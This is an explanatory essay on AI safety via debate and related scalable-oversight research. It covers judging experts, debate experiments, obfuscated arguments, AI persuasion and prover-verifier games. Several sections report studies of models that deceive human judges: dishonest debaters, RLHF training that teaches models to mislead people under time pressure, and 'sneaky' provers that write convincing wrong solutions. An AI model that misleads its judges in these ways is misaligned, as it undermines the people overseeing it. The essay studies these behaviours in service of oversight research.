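In *direct* argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in believing a conclusion because she becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support it. This is hard for a novice, because many of an expert's premises are "esoteric", meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. In *indirect* argumentative justification, the hearer infers from the way someone argues that he knows more than his opponent, and so that his conclusion is more likely to be right. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other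 presents, and the other offers none in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true, but Goldman thinks she has some reason to believe the first expert.

Goldman is much more cautious about treating speed and smoothness as signs of expertise than he is about an unanswered rebuttal, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject. Speed and smoothness are worth even less as signs with language models, which can write persuasively even when they are wrong. Even an unanswered rebuttal depends on a capable opponent, because a model that argues alone can leave out an objection it couldn't have met.

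### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two opposing models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets the reward, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example, a person asks two models where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express application takes only two weeks. She might never have thought of the passport, but she can check how long an express application takes.

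The debate proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a false claim rests on a chain of 1,000 steps. The judge couldn't check them all, but the honest model can point to the faulty one, so she has to check only that step. If the liar defends it with another chain of steps, the honest model can point to the faulty step in that chain too. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose full justification would be far too long for her to read. If debate works, it reduces an argument she could have judged only indirectly to one small point she can check herself.

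Irving and his co-authors tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them. However, a debater can't mislead a judge with pixels in the way it can with sentences.

Experiments with text mostly use long stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't, apart from short quotations. Early results were poor. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for opposite answers didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. Longer exchanges worked better:

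| Study | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023), human debaters | people | 84% | 74% after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer |
| Khan and colleagues (2024), AI debaters | people | 88% | 60% without any help |
| Khan and colleagues (2024), AI debaters | weaker language models | 76% | 48% without any help |

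Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or a wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one model.

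The mixed results matter most for claims that nobody can check. In the story experiments, the debaters could quote a text that settled the question, and a program could confirm that the quotations were genuine. If the judge is just less capable than the debaters, there may be no such text to quote.

Debates also have a track record, so a person can treat a debate's verdict like any other evidence. Suppose she is 80% confident in a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, and debates give the right verdict 88% of the time. If the answer wins the debate, her confidence rises to about 97% (odds of about 29 to 1, up from 4 to 1). If it loses, her confidence falls to about 35% (odds of about 0.55 to 1). This assumes that the debate's errors are unrelated to the model's, and that debates are as accurate on her question as they were on the stories.

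### When a false argument is more persuasive

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano, both defenders of debate, described a case in which a false claim may be easier to defend than to refute. An "obfuscated argument" is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. The honest model may correctly reject the conclusion and still be unable to identify the faulty step. If it challenges steps one by one, almost all of those it picks will be sound, and the judge may well side with the dishonest model.

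A later version of debate tries to remove the advantage. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have one model break its claim into smaller claims, while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second model can express doubt about a long argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest model can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

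Another worry is that judges may respond to persuasion rather than truth. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier experiment on political issues with almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

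Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that people approved of, then asked people to judge the models' answers under a time limit. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems.

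A defender of debate can reply that these studies measured what happens when a persuasive system has no equally persuasive opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. The reply is good for questions about a story, where the better debater finds the better quotation. Nobody has shown that it also holds for questions where a false answer appeals to something the judge already believes and the true one is hard to explain.

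### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Researchers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept, either correct ones ("helpful") or wrong ones ("sneaky"). The researchers then retrained the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeated the process.

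As the rounds went on, people with little time became better at telling the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. When the researchers instead rewarded the prover only for right answers, its accuracy rose about twice as much, but its solutions became harder for people to check.

When such a solution looks right, that is stronger evidence that it is right than it was for the people in Wen's experiment, because the model that wrote it was trained against a verifier that had itself been trained on deliberately deceptive solutions. But the verifier was trained on school mathematics problems with known answers. On a question that no one can answer, its users would have to check the solution's steps themselves or assume that what the verifier learned still works.
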